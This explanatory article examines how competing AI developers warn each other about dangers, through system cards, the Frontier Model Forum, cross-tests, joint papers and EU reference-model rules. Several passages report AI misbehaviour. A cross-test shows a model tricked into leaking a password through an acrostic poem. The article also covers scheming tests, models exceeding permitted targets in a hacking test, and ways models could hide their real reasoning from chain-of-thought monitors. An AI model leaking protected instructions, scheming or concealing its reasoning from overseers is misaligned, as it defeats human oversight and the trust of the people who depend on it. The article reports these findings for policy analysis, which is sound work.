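# Safety warnings between competing AI developers, and whether followers defer to leaders

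## What does it mean for one AI developer to signal danger to another?

Companies that build advanced AI models usually discover the dangers in them before outsiders do, and competitors learn of those dangers from what the discoverer says and does. For example, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (April 2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Instead of putting the model on general sale, the company gave selected organizations access so that they could repair their software first. Rival developers learned of an advance in AI from the same announcement that alerted defenders to the danger.

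A *safety signal* is any statement or act by a developer that lets others learn that a danger exists or has become serious. Signals can be unintentional, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in a 2023 brief on signalling in AI. For example, a company that quietly delays a launch may leave its competitors guessing why. Their response is harder to predict. They might run their own tests, take the other company's word for it, suspect a publicity stunt, or speed up.

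### Leaders, followers and their documents

A *leader* is a developer whose models are at or near the highest current capability. A *follower* is a developer whose best models trail the leader's by months or more. These roles change over time, and a company can lead at finding software flaws while trailing in biology. Followers can still build dangerous models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, counts a system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art, a definition that includes many followers' systems.

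Many developers have a *safety framework*, a published policy on which capabilities they test for and what they do when those capabilities appear. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve of these policies. They usually centre on *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. One of OpenAI's thresholds is meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. *Safeguards* are measures that reduce the harm a model can do, including refusals, filters, restricted access, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). When leading developers release a major model, they also publish a *system card*, a report on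 its capabilities, tests and safeguards.

Developers' safety policies vary considerably even though they share a vocabulary. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve policies, but capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frameworks also differ in how often they require testing and in how drastic their remedies are; some provide for deleting a model's weights, others only for pausing development. So when a company announces that a model has crossed its threshold, a rival can't assume that its own policy contains the same threshold.

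Safety signals take four forms. Developers make statements, such as Anthropic's prediction in April that capabilities like these would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. They publish documents, chiefly system cards and frameworks. They take actions that cost them money, as Anthropic did when it gave up general sales of the model and committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the defensive work. They also stay silent, which competitors can read as a signal, though they have to guess what it means.

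### What a follower can take from a warning

A follower can borrow up to three judgements from a leader, and they don't have to travel together.

The simplest warning one developer can give another is that a danger exists. If a leader's model has broken into well-defended software, one demonstration that others can check is enough to show that models can do this. Nobody needs to share the leader's values or testing methods to accept it.

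Saying that the danger has become *serious* is a bigger claim, because it depends on where the developer sets its threshold. OpenAI's biological threshold covers helping novices create known threats. Google DeepMind's, as METR quotes it, covers helping people with low to medium resources in a way that adds to expected harm "at severe scale". The same test results could plausibly meet one threshold but not the other, so a follower that accepts a leader's judgment of "serious" is accepting the leader's threshold as well as its evidence.

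A developer's judgement about which precautions to take is the part of its warning least likely to apply to another developer, because the right precautions depend on a company's customers, its existing filters and how it distributes its models. For example, a company that lets anyone download its models can't adopt a leader's restricted-access programme without changing its business.

*Deference* means adopting a rival's judgement about a danger in place of one's own. A follower can defer on whether the danger exists, how serious it is, or how to respond. It can accept that the danger exists and still conclude from its own tests that its model is nowhere near posing it. If a leader's warning prompts a follower to test its model and act on the results, the warning was valuable, but the follower hasn't deferred on whether its own model is dangerous.

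Outside observers can easily mistake independent agreement or imitation for deference. Two developers may independently restrict similar models in the same month because each tested its own and disliked what it found. Or a follower may imitate a visible precaution because customers and regulators have come to expect it, without forming any view of the danger. Imitation can still be useful. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) considers how well-meaning companies might use their position as technological leaders to create norms, and a company can follow a norm without sharing the belief behind it. But a company that is only imitating is likely to copy just the precautions that customers and regulators can see. If it restricts its public product without changing the security of its weights, it is probably imitating.

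Dates are the first evidence to check when judging whether a rival responded to a warning, but they can mislead. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, notes that OpenAI expanded a programme of trusted access to its cybersecurity tools shortly after Anthropic's April announcement. The programme had been running since February, so the expansion was not necessarily a response. Ding concludes that public records can't establish whether the announcement altered OpenAI's release schedule. Ding recommends comparing a rival's actions with its schedule before the warning to judge whether it sped up. The same comparison would help to show whether it slowed down.

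The follower's reasoning would be better evidence. Test results of its own that predate the precaution suggest it agreed independently, while a risk assessment that relies on the leader's findings, without comparable tests, suggests it deferred. The follower's response to a retraction by the leader would be even more revealing, because a follower that had deferred should relax its precautions, while one with its own bad test results should keep them. Most of this evidence is in internal files, so outsiders can usually reach only provisional conclusions about who deferred to whom.

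### Why followers might look to leaders, and why it matters

A follower can have good reasons to rely on a leader's judgement. Leaders encounter new capabilities first. Ding's formal model of warnings therefore assumes that more advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, an assumption that is hard to dispute. Leaders also tend to have larger testing teams, and thorough testing takes computing power that a small company may prefer to use for training. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes shared computing resources for safety tests, partly to support smaller labs.

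Developers sometimes rely explicitly on what happened with other developers' models, which can reassure them as well as alarm them. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* is a template for developers behind the frontier. It lets a company treat its model as safe from catastrophic risk if the model trails the general capabilities of the frontier at some past date (early 2024, say), scores well below both human experts and the frontier models of that time on easy-to-run tests of dangerous skills, and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. Presumably the reasoning is that those older models were released and no catastrophe followed. Relying on that record saves a follower a lot of work.

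When developers wait for a leader's warning, their errors stop being independent. Suppose five developers have models that share a danger, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. If all five test separately and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that they all miss it is about 1 in 3,000. If four of them wait for the fifth, it's 1 in 5. These numbers are invented, and they exaggerate the contrast because companies that use similar tests will make similar mistakes even when they work separately, but waiting still makes it more likely that everyone misses the danger. If the leader finds a danger and keeps quiet, the followers will also carry on as if there were none. A false alarm would spread in the same way, and companies would withhold useful products for no reason.

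### When a warning deserves belief

Economists have studied how an informed party can convince an uninformed one when their interests differ. Three of their ideas are enough to describe most safety signals.

The first is *cheap talk*, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". An example is a chief executive telling an interviewer that the next generation of models will be dangerous. Such a remark can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a firm that has one job for an able worker and another for a less able one, and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If Sally prefers the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless, she would claim to be able either way,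 so her claim carries no information. With even odds on her ability, the firm in the example earns 1.5 on average by giving her the undemanding job and 0.5 by giving her the demanding one, so she gets the undemanding job even if she is able and says so. Likewise, rivals learn nothing from a leader's warning about a real danger if they think it would give the same warning without one.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out the case between full trust and none. A sender whose interests differ a little from the listener's can still be informative, but only in coarse terms, and the messages must get coarser as their interests diverge. Suppose the true danger is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and a leader wants followers to believe it is 0.1 higher than it is, perhaps because frightened rivals move more slowly. Precise figures fail because followers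 would subtract 0.1 and the leader would add another 0.1 to make up for it. Two vague messages can work. If the leader reports "minor" below 0.3 and "serious" above, followers who understand this will estimate 0.15 when they hear "minor" and 0.65 when they hear "serious". At exactly 0.3, the leader wants them to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so it gains nothing by switching words. It prefers "minor" below that point and "serious" above it. With a bias of 0.1, a third message would not work, and at 0.25 even two stop working.

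Farrell and Rabin suggest that, in practice, people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. OpenAI's chief executive evidently asked this about Anthropic's April announcement and, according to Ding, called the presentation "fear-based marketing" in an interview.

A *costly signal* is an act whose cost helps make it believable, but a high cost isn't enough. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that education can reveal ability only if it costs able people less. In its example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and a unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers ½. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units and 1 to everyone else. If *y* is between 1 and 2, the less productive workers won't get *y* units, because 2 − *y* is less than the 1 they get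 without education. The more productive workers will, because 2 − *y*/2 is more than 1. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer couldn't tell them apart.

A developer can signal danger by holding back a finished model. By Spence's logic, this is informative if the developer gives up less by holding back a dangerous model than a safe one, which seems likely because releasing a dangerous model invites lawsuits and public anger. But a developer without enough computing power to serve the public gives up little in either case, so a follower that suspects such a shortage should discount the signal. This is a question of what *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* calls fakeability, or how hard it is to send a signal without doing the thing it stands for. A sender may also be able to pay a cost up front and offset it later. CSET calls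 such costs "reducible," and the term fits a developer that gives away credits for its own product and then charges the same users once the credits run out.

CSET uses "costly signal" more broadly than Spence, to include promises that a developer would suffer for breaking, such as a public commitment to test models. Such promises depend on reputation, which Spence deliberately left out because job seekers enter the market too rarely to build one. AI developers warn the same few rivals year after year, so a false alarm could damage their credibility later even if issuing it required no sacrifice.

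The third idea is *verifiable disclosure*, where the sender can hide information but can't falsify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this as one of the two main traditions in the theory of direct communication, alongside the one that began with Sobel and Crawford. In the standard example, from Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman can show or conceal facts about a product but can't misstate them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. A salesman with excellent facts shows them. Buyers then infer that a salesman who shows nothing has less than excellent facts, so one with good facts does better to show them too. The same reasoning applies to each weaker set of facts, until buyers assume the worst about anything withheld and the salesman discloses everything.

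Software flaws suit this kind of disclosure. Anthropic described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, after the maintainers had repaired it, so specialists could examine the details. For flaws still awaiting repair, it published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a text that don't reveal the text. Until Anthropic releases the details, outsiders can tell only that it had written something down. After that, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text is the one Anthropic held in April.

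Milgrom's result also suggests that followers could discourage silence by assuming the worst of any leader that publishes nothing, but this probably won't work here. The argument requires a buyer who can tell when the salesman is hiding something. Milgrom raises but doesn't solve the harder case, where the buyer can't verify how many facts the salesman has. Followers are in that position because they seldom know which tests a leader has run. It's also unclear what "the worst" would be. A salesman always wants the product to look good, but a dangerous capability looks like a liability to a regulator and like technical skill to a customer, so a developer might have reason to hide it from one and advertise it to the other.

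## Through which channels do developers share warnings?

How much a follower learns about a leader's tests depends on how the leader shares the results. A developer can publish them, share them privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, let a competitor run its own tests, or have its researchers write a paper with a competitor's researchers. Engineers presumably also pass warnings to former colleagues, but these conversations leave little record for outsiders to study.

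### System cards and risk reports

Anyone can read a system card, including developers that the leaders would never brief in private. A card can give both a model's risk rating and the rule for what the developer may do at that rating. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, from January 2025, rated the model as medium risk for persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and as low risk for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's rules at the time, it could release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could keep developing only those that scored high or lower.

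The same card contained a small warning. o3-mini was the first model to reach medium risk on autonomy, because it was better at coding and research engineering, although it still did badly on the tests of real machine-learning research that mattered for a high rating. A rival could learn that autonomy was rising and that OpenAI didn't yet consider it serious. The rival would have needed comparable tests to assess its own model, but developers keep some of the most useful test material out of public documents because it could help an attacker.

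System cards also arrive late, when a developer's own staff may have known the results for weeks. Risk reports can take even longer. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models Anthropic was using as of summer 2025, but the company didn't release the report until October 28. They judged the risk that these models would act against their developers' intentions and contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one internal and one by METR, an outside organization. But the conclusion covers only Anthropic's models as Anthropic uses them, so a follower can't treat it as reassurance about its own.

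Once a model is on sale, rivals can test it themselves to check many of the claims in its system card. They can't do this with a model the developer holds back. Competitors without access to Claude Mythos Preview, for example, could read the scores in its system card but not reproduce them.

A follower can also track published scores over time instead of relying on warnings. In June, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a US House subcommittee that the newest models' hacking abilities should not have surprised anyone (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He pointed to a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. Leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic then reported 93% for Mythos.

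This is decent evidence that followers had been warned that AI was getting better at coding, but coding is a different skill from breaking into systems. On hacking itself, Meserole cited previously unknown flaws that AI had found in real software. A Berkeley team found 15 using the leading models of spring 2025, and Google's Big Sleep agent found roughly 20 that summer. Anthropic reported thousands in April 2026. Followers could have predicted that increase from the earlier numbers only by assuming very steep growth, so Anthropic's announcement probably did tell them something new.

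### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members' fees fund the nonprofit, and members' representatives sit on its board, according to its *Our mission* page. One of its jobs is to give competitors a confidential way to warn each other of dangers.

At first it did this informally. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and when OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the Forum helped to notify researchers at the other companies. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as voluntary, narrow in scope and open only to members. It covers three categories:

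- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from.
- *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or to manipulate them. Members can share who the attackers may be, how they operate and what traces they leave.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or operating autonomously.

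Reports on capabilities of concern are the closest to the warnings that matter most for followers, because they reveal that models can now do something dangerous. Jailbreak reports are also useful, but mostly for repairing safeguards against dangers a company already recognizes.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 stated that members had shared the information the agreement covers. Its examples were security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. None was a dangerous capability that one member had discovered and reported to the others. The update is therefore weak evidence that members make such reports, though some may exist and be too sensitive to describe.

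The Forum also used the agreement to produce guidance on how models should respond to *dual-use prompts* (requests that could serve either harmless or harmful ends) in biology and cybersecurity, along with datasets for testing the models. Followers may get more from these than from a warning, because a shared test lets a company examine its own model without having to take a rival's word.

The agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it sets deadlines, whether members must respond to warnings they receive, or whether a company may hold back whatever it considers commercially sensitive. The word "voluntary" suggests that a member that discovers a dangerous capability may report it but doesn't have to. The Forum gave no counts, dates or senders in its February update. The companies fund and oversee the Forum, which is a reason to want numbers behind its account of its own success,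 though not to reject it. The Forum published another brief on information sharing in May 2026, and the next month Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law let companies share.

### Who is outside the Forum

Meserole named the same six members in June 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page, with entries up to the end of July, lists no announcement of a new member after Amazon and Meta. The six don't include xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, or any Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot.

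Most developers outside the Frontier Model Forum could probably meet its technical requirement. The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so followers some months behind the leaders can qualify on that test. But applicants must also show a commitment to safety, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists further conditions, including safety reviews that can delay or suspend a model's deployment and at least three years of financial support and participation.

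These conditions tend to select companies that already take safety seriously, but a warning might do more good at other companies. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, gave failing marks to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which belongs to the Forum. The grades suggest that the private channel misses some of the developers with the weakest precautions. They don't show that membership makes a company safer, since careful companies are more likely to qualify.

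The Forum seems to recognize the problem. In February 2026 it announced plans to pilot voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. Its publications page has no announcement that the pilot has begun. When Meserole described the agreement to Congress in June, he mentioned only the Forum's members as parties.

### Sharing against a commercial threat

The clearest public example of rivals using the Forum concerns the copying of their products. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* cited unnamed people familiar with the matter who said the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect *adversarial distillation*. This is the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs, at scale and against the owner's terms of service.

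The companies appear to have moved quickly. According to the dates in Meserole's testimony, Google and OpenAI both raised the issue in documents dated February 12, 2026, and Anthropic published on it on February 23, the same day as the Forum's own brief. Bloomberg's report followed six weeks later. The Forum had taken much longer to reach a general agreement on sharing, from its launch in July 2023 to March 2025, but this comparison exaggerates the difference because the lawyers had already done the groundwork by 2026.

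This episode is some evidence that rivals share more readily when the threat is to their revenue, but revenue may not be the best explanation. Copying hurts every leading developer, the culprits are outside the group, and a company that reports a suspicious cluster of accounts reveals nothing about its next model. Most of this is also true of jailbreaks, which threaten revenue less directly and which members were already sharing before Bloomberg's report. In both cases, a company gives up very little by warning the others.

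If a company discovered a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, warning the others would reveal what is now possible and roughly how far ahead the company is. If companies share less when they have more to lose by sharing, the Forum is least likely to carry this kind of warning. Neither the 2025 announcement nor the 2026 update contains an example of one.

The companies also had a safety reason to act against distillation, so their motives may have been mixed. Meserole argued that a copied model acquires the original's capabilities without its safeguards, and that malicious users can exploit it if the copier releases it openly.

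Whatever the motives, the campaign probably makes it harder to warn Chinese developers about anything else. They aren't members of the Forum, and its members now use it to watch for copying by Chinese companies. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought cooperation on distillation despite tensions between their chief executives, and that the companies' complaints came with arguments for restricting chip exports to China. A Chinese developer that received a safety warning from the same companies could reasonably wonder whether it was another attempt to slow China down.

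### Testing each other's models

A cross-test lets one developer examine another's model directly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the interface paying customers use, and compared them with four of its own models. Each company switched off some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI wanted to see what kinds of bad behaviour the models would attempt under pressure, and didn't try to estimate how likely real-world harm was.

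In one test, testers put a password in a model's instructions and tried to coax it out. When a tester demanded a poem whose initial letters spelled the password, adding that the password was not "mushroom", Opus 4 wrote a poem that spelled "mushroom". Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 got perfect scores on this test. In one run of a harder version, Opus 4 correctly identified the trick in its reasoning but still gave the password away.

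OpenAI found that the Claude models were generally good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to test whether models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and made more errors. In tests for scheming, where a model deceives people in pursuit of a goal, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best.

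Anthropic's tests found different weaknesses. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were the most likely to comply with malicious requests, including some related to terrorist attacks. OpenAI reported that o3 had performed well and that Anthropic had found room for improvement in several areas, including cooperation with misuse.

OpenAI's staff devised some of the hardest conversations by probing OpenAI's own models, then replayed them word for word to Claude. OpenAI therefore expected Claude to do well on them and warned against reading the scores as a strict ranking.

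The exchange doesn't look much like deference. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, so the two companies had largely reached the same view on those points separately. OpenAI seems to have gained new situations to test, such as how a model behaves when it could act as a whistleblower. It also claimed improvements on misuse and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in GPT-5, but it launched that model in early August, before either company had published its findings. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic's findings influenced the model.

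The exercise was limited as an early warning because customers were already using every model in it. Access was also fragile. Around the same time, Anthropic restricted OpenAI's use of Claude over its terms of service, as SQ Magazine noted. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic have not announced a second round of testing each other's models, though they came close to agreeing on one, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, published in September 2026. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays an account in which the talks reached the contract stage before the companies dropped the plan for unknown reasons. Ehsan's guesses at the cause are plausible but unconfirmed. A tester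 would learn where its competitor's model breaks and could collect outputs for distillation. There is also a legal risk, because a company that released a model despite a documented warning from a rival would have created evidence against itself. That risk would make a warning harder to ignore, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to refuse the test.

In July 2026, Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, suggested that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. In September he proposed that developers also let competitors test each new model before launch. The Chinese-language report by 李, *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, describes his reasoning that developers overlook their own mistakes, as writers do when they proofread their own work, and that logs of the testers' activity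 would reveal any attempt at copying. Musk added that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI were calling their own models very dangerous, and that others should believe them. This was an unusually direct endorsement of a rival's warning, but it did not commit xAI to anything, and it came two months after the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade on safety and dropped it from fourth place to seventh.

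Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a new standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they are modeling it on FINRA, the organization through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. All three companies already belong to the Forum, so the new body would help followers outside the Forum only if it admitted them or published what it learned.

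Outside testers who examine several companies' models can also pass warnings between those companies. On August 3, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and a competitor had gone beyond the permitted targets in a hacking test that began on July 25.

### Papers by rival developers' staff

Researchers at competing companies sometimes issue a warning together. The best-known example is *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues published in July 2025, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and overseers who read it can sometimes catch a model planning to cheat or deceive. The warning is that overseers may lose this ability.

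The paper describes several ways this could happen. If developers reward a model only for correct final answers, its written reasoning may drift away from ordinary language. If they train the reasoning itself to look acceptable, the model may learn to write harmless text while its real reasons stay hidden. Newer model designs might do most of their reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read. The paper recommends that developers measure how readable their models' reasoning is and consider the results when deciding how to train and release those models.

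This danger suits a joint warning. A developer that gave up a useful training method to keep its model's reasoning readable could fall behind one that didn't, so each has a reason to want the others to hold back too. If only one company had issued the warning, its competitors might have suspected a ploy to slow them down, but that is harder to suspect when their own colleagues have signed. The co-authors could still share a bias, for instance towards oversight methods that their employers already use.

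Joint papers don't commit developers to anything, however, because researchers sign for themselves. They are also slow to write and tend to deal with general problems, so a follower won't learn from one that a particular model has just become dangerous. But a paper can draw the industry's attention to a subject. The Forum published its own brief on chain-of-thought monitorability in January 2026, six months after this paper, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the paper prompted it.

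| Channel | Audience | Speed | Verifiability | Reach to followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards and risk reports | Anyone | Usually at a model's release; some risk reports take months longer | Outsiders can retest a released model, but not one the developer withholds | All followers, though without the most sensitive test material |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies | Potentially fast, but the Forum publishes no dates | Members can examine what they receive; outsiders can check almost nothing | Members only, which excludes xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers |
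| Cross-tests | The two companies, then anyone who reads the published results | Months in 2025, on models already released | High for the tester; outsiders can repeat some of the tests | All followers can read the findings, but only about the models in the exchange |
| Joint papers | Anyone | Months | Readers can judge the argument and any published experiments | All followers, with general advice and little about specific models |

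## May a follower rely on a leader's risk assessment under current safety rules?

If a leader tests a powerful model and reports in its system card that the risk is acceptable, a developer with a weaker model might hope to skip some expensive tests. Current rules allow this only in part. The European Union's code of practice lets a developer drop outside evaluation and some publication duties after a favourable comparison with another model. But the developer still has to test its own model, and a competitor's closed model will rarely qualify for the comparison. Voluntary policies vary, and several developers behind the leaders had published none by the end of 2025.

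### The inference and its assumptions

A follower that wants to rely on a leader's assessment would argue roughly as follows:

1. The leader tested its model for a particular danger and judged the risk acceptable.
2. The follower's model scores no higher than the leader's on general benchmarks, which are standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and similar skills.
3. So the risk from the follower's model is acceptable too.

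This is partial deference, because the follower measures its own model's scores but relies on the leader's assessment of how dangerous a model with such scores can be.

The conclusion follows from the two premises only if several other conditions hold. The leader's judgement must be correct, and the follower must agree with the leader about how much risk is acceptable. General scores must rise and fall with dangerous ability, so that a model that is worse at mathematics and programming is also worse at tasks such as planning a biological attack. If the leader relied on safeguards, the follower's must be about as good. The two models must also reach similar users with similar tools, because an assessment of a model behind a filtered interface is weak evidence about a model that anyone can download.

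Whether a leader's risk assessment applies to a follower's model depends on why the leader found the risk acceptable. If the leader's testers tried hard to get dangerous help from the model and failed, a weaker model probably can't give that help either, whatever its safeguards. But if the leader's model could give dangerous help and only its filters made the risk acceptable, a follower without those filters can't rely on the assessment. As leaders' models improve, more of their assessments will have to depend on safeguards, so fewer will be useful to followers.

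### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* offers companies a policy based on this inference. A company that adopts it runs only cheap tests as long as its models stay clearly behind past leaders and have had no special training on chemical or biological data.

A model stays exempt only if it scores below a cut-off on every general benchmark the company has chosen. METR's examples include MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The template leaves the cut-offs blank for the company to fill in, though they are meant to be below the best scores of early 2024. As a guide, it lists the scores of well-known models, such as 85.7% on MMLU for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

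The company sets similar cut-offs for dangerous skills and also compares models with human experts. On BioLP-Bench, a test on biological laboratory protocols, the average expert scored 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 scored 33% and GPT-4o scored 20%. Other tests cover finding software flaws and programming. METR uses programming tests as an easy-to-run indicator of whether a model could automate AI research.

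When any of these conditions fails, the company must begin full testing, which looks for dangerous capabilities directly. If it can't rule one out, it must put the matching safeguards in place or halt development and deployment until they are in place. It repeats the full tests whenever it trains a model with at least four times the effective computing power of the last one it tested, and at least every six months. Under the template, a company that is still exempt also forecasts how much more computing power would take its models past the cut-offs, so that it doesn't cross them unexpectedly. It shares these forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months.

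Even within full testing, a company may argue that its model lacks a dangerous capability by comparing the model's general abilities with those of a model that already has a reported evaluation. METR doesn't restrict this comparison to the company's own models, so a leader's published evaluation could serve. The provision covers only the stronger version of the inference, in which the other model lacks the capability. The company must also submit its findings to an internal committee and an outside organization, which decide what it has ruled out.

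METR describes its templates as "illustrative only" on its *Published company policies* page, so developers don't have to follow this one. Its usefulness also depends heavily on the date in the cut-offs. A follower only months behind the leaders in late 2026 will have long since passed the models of early 2024. The follower could use a later date, but later models are worse reference points. OpenAI had already rated o3-mini as medium risk for biological and other weapons in January 2025. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale in April 2026, so scoring below that model would be weak evidence of safety.

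### Reference models in the EU's code

The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models by comparing their capabilities with those of the leading models, before any assessment of their safety. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which it attributes to models with high-impact capabilities, defined as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's research service, includes a proposal for measuring this. It would identify the most capable models by running a diverse set of benchmarks and applying principal components analysis, a statistical method that condenses many correlated scores into a few underlying ones.

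These duties might therefore not apply to a model far enough behind the leaders' models, whether or not the leaders' models are safe. Read literally, the definition sets a threshold that rises as the leaders' models improve. A model that could help someone make a weapon might fall below the threshold after two years while remaining just as dangerous.

The Act limits this problem by presuming systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. But the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety rules want the European Commission to reconsider that threshold. They wrote the rules for about 5 to 15 developers and cited estimates that hundreds of models would cross the threshold within a few years.

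Developers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the Act by following *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. Appendix 2 of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* allows a developer to compare its model with a *safe reference model*. The comparison applies to one risk at a time, so a model can be a suitable reference for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. A reference model has to meet three conditions:

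- **History.** The model was on the market before the Commission published the chapter. Failing that, it has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, has the report.
- **Visibility.** The developer making the comparison has "sufficient visibility" into the model's characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, behavioural tendencies and safeguards.
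- **No contrary evidence.** The developer has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk from the model is unacceptable.

The developer can then call its own model *similarly safe or safer* if that model passes a comparison on three points:

- **Scenarios.** The developer foresees no materially different way in which its model could cause the harm.
- **Scores.** The model scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks, both general ones and ones specific to the risk. The developer may disregard a minor increase in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
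- **Other differences.** The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

These rules are stricter than the simple inference, which uses only general scores and ignores safeguards. They also require a wide safety margin to cover measurement errors and gaps in the developer's knowledge of the reference model.

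The visibility condition is the main obstacle to relying on a leader's assessment. The Code presumes that a developer has sufficient visibility into its own models. It presumes the same for a competitor's model only if the follower has all the information it would need to do the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters. System cards don't contain all this information. The Code doesn't expressly forbid a follower from trying to prove sufficient visibility without the parameters, but the follower would still need details of the architecture, which leaders usually keep secret.

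In practice, a developer will mostly compare a new model with one of its own older models or with an open-weight model. The rules allow it to rely on someone else's assessment when it could have done the assessment itself, which is close to the opposite of deference.

### What the follower gains, and what happens if the reference fails

A successful comparison removes several duties that expose a model to outside scrutiny. The developer no longer needs independent evaluators to test the model for that risk before release. It also doesn't have to give independent evaluators free access afterwards, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model, and if all its models qualify, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety framework either. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer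 also doesn't have to update the report every six months.

The developer must still run its own evaluations and send the AI Office a report justifying both its choice of reference model and its claim that the new model is no more dangerous. The AI Office can then check the comparison, but others who might have noticed a mistake independently, such as outside testers and readers of the published summary, may never get the chance. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on how closely the AI Office reads the reports.

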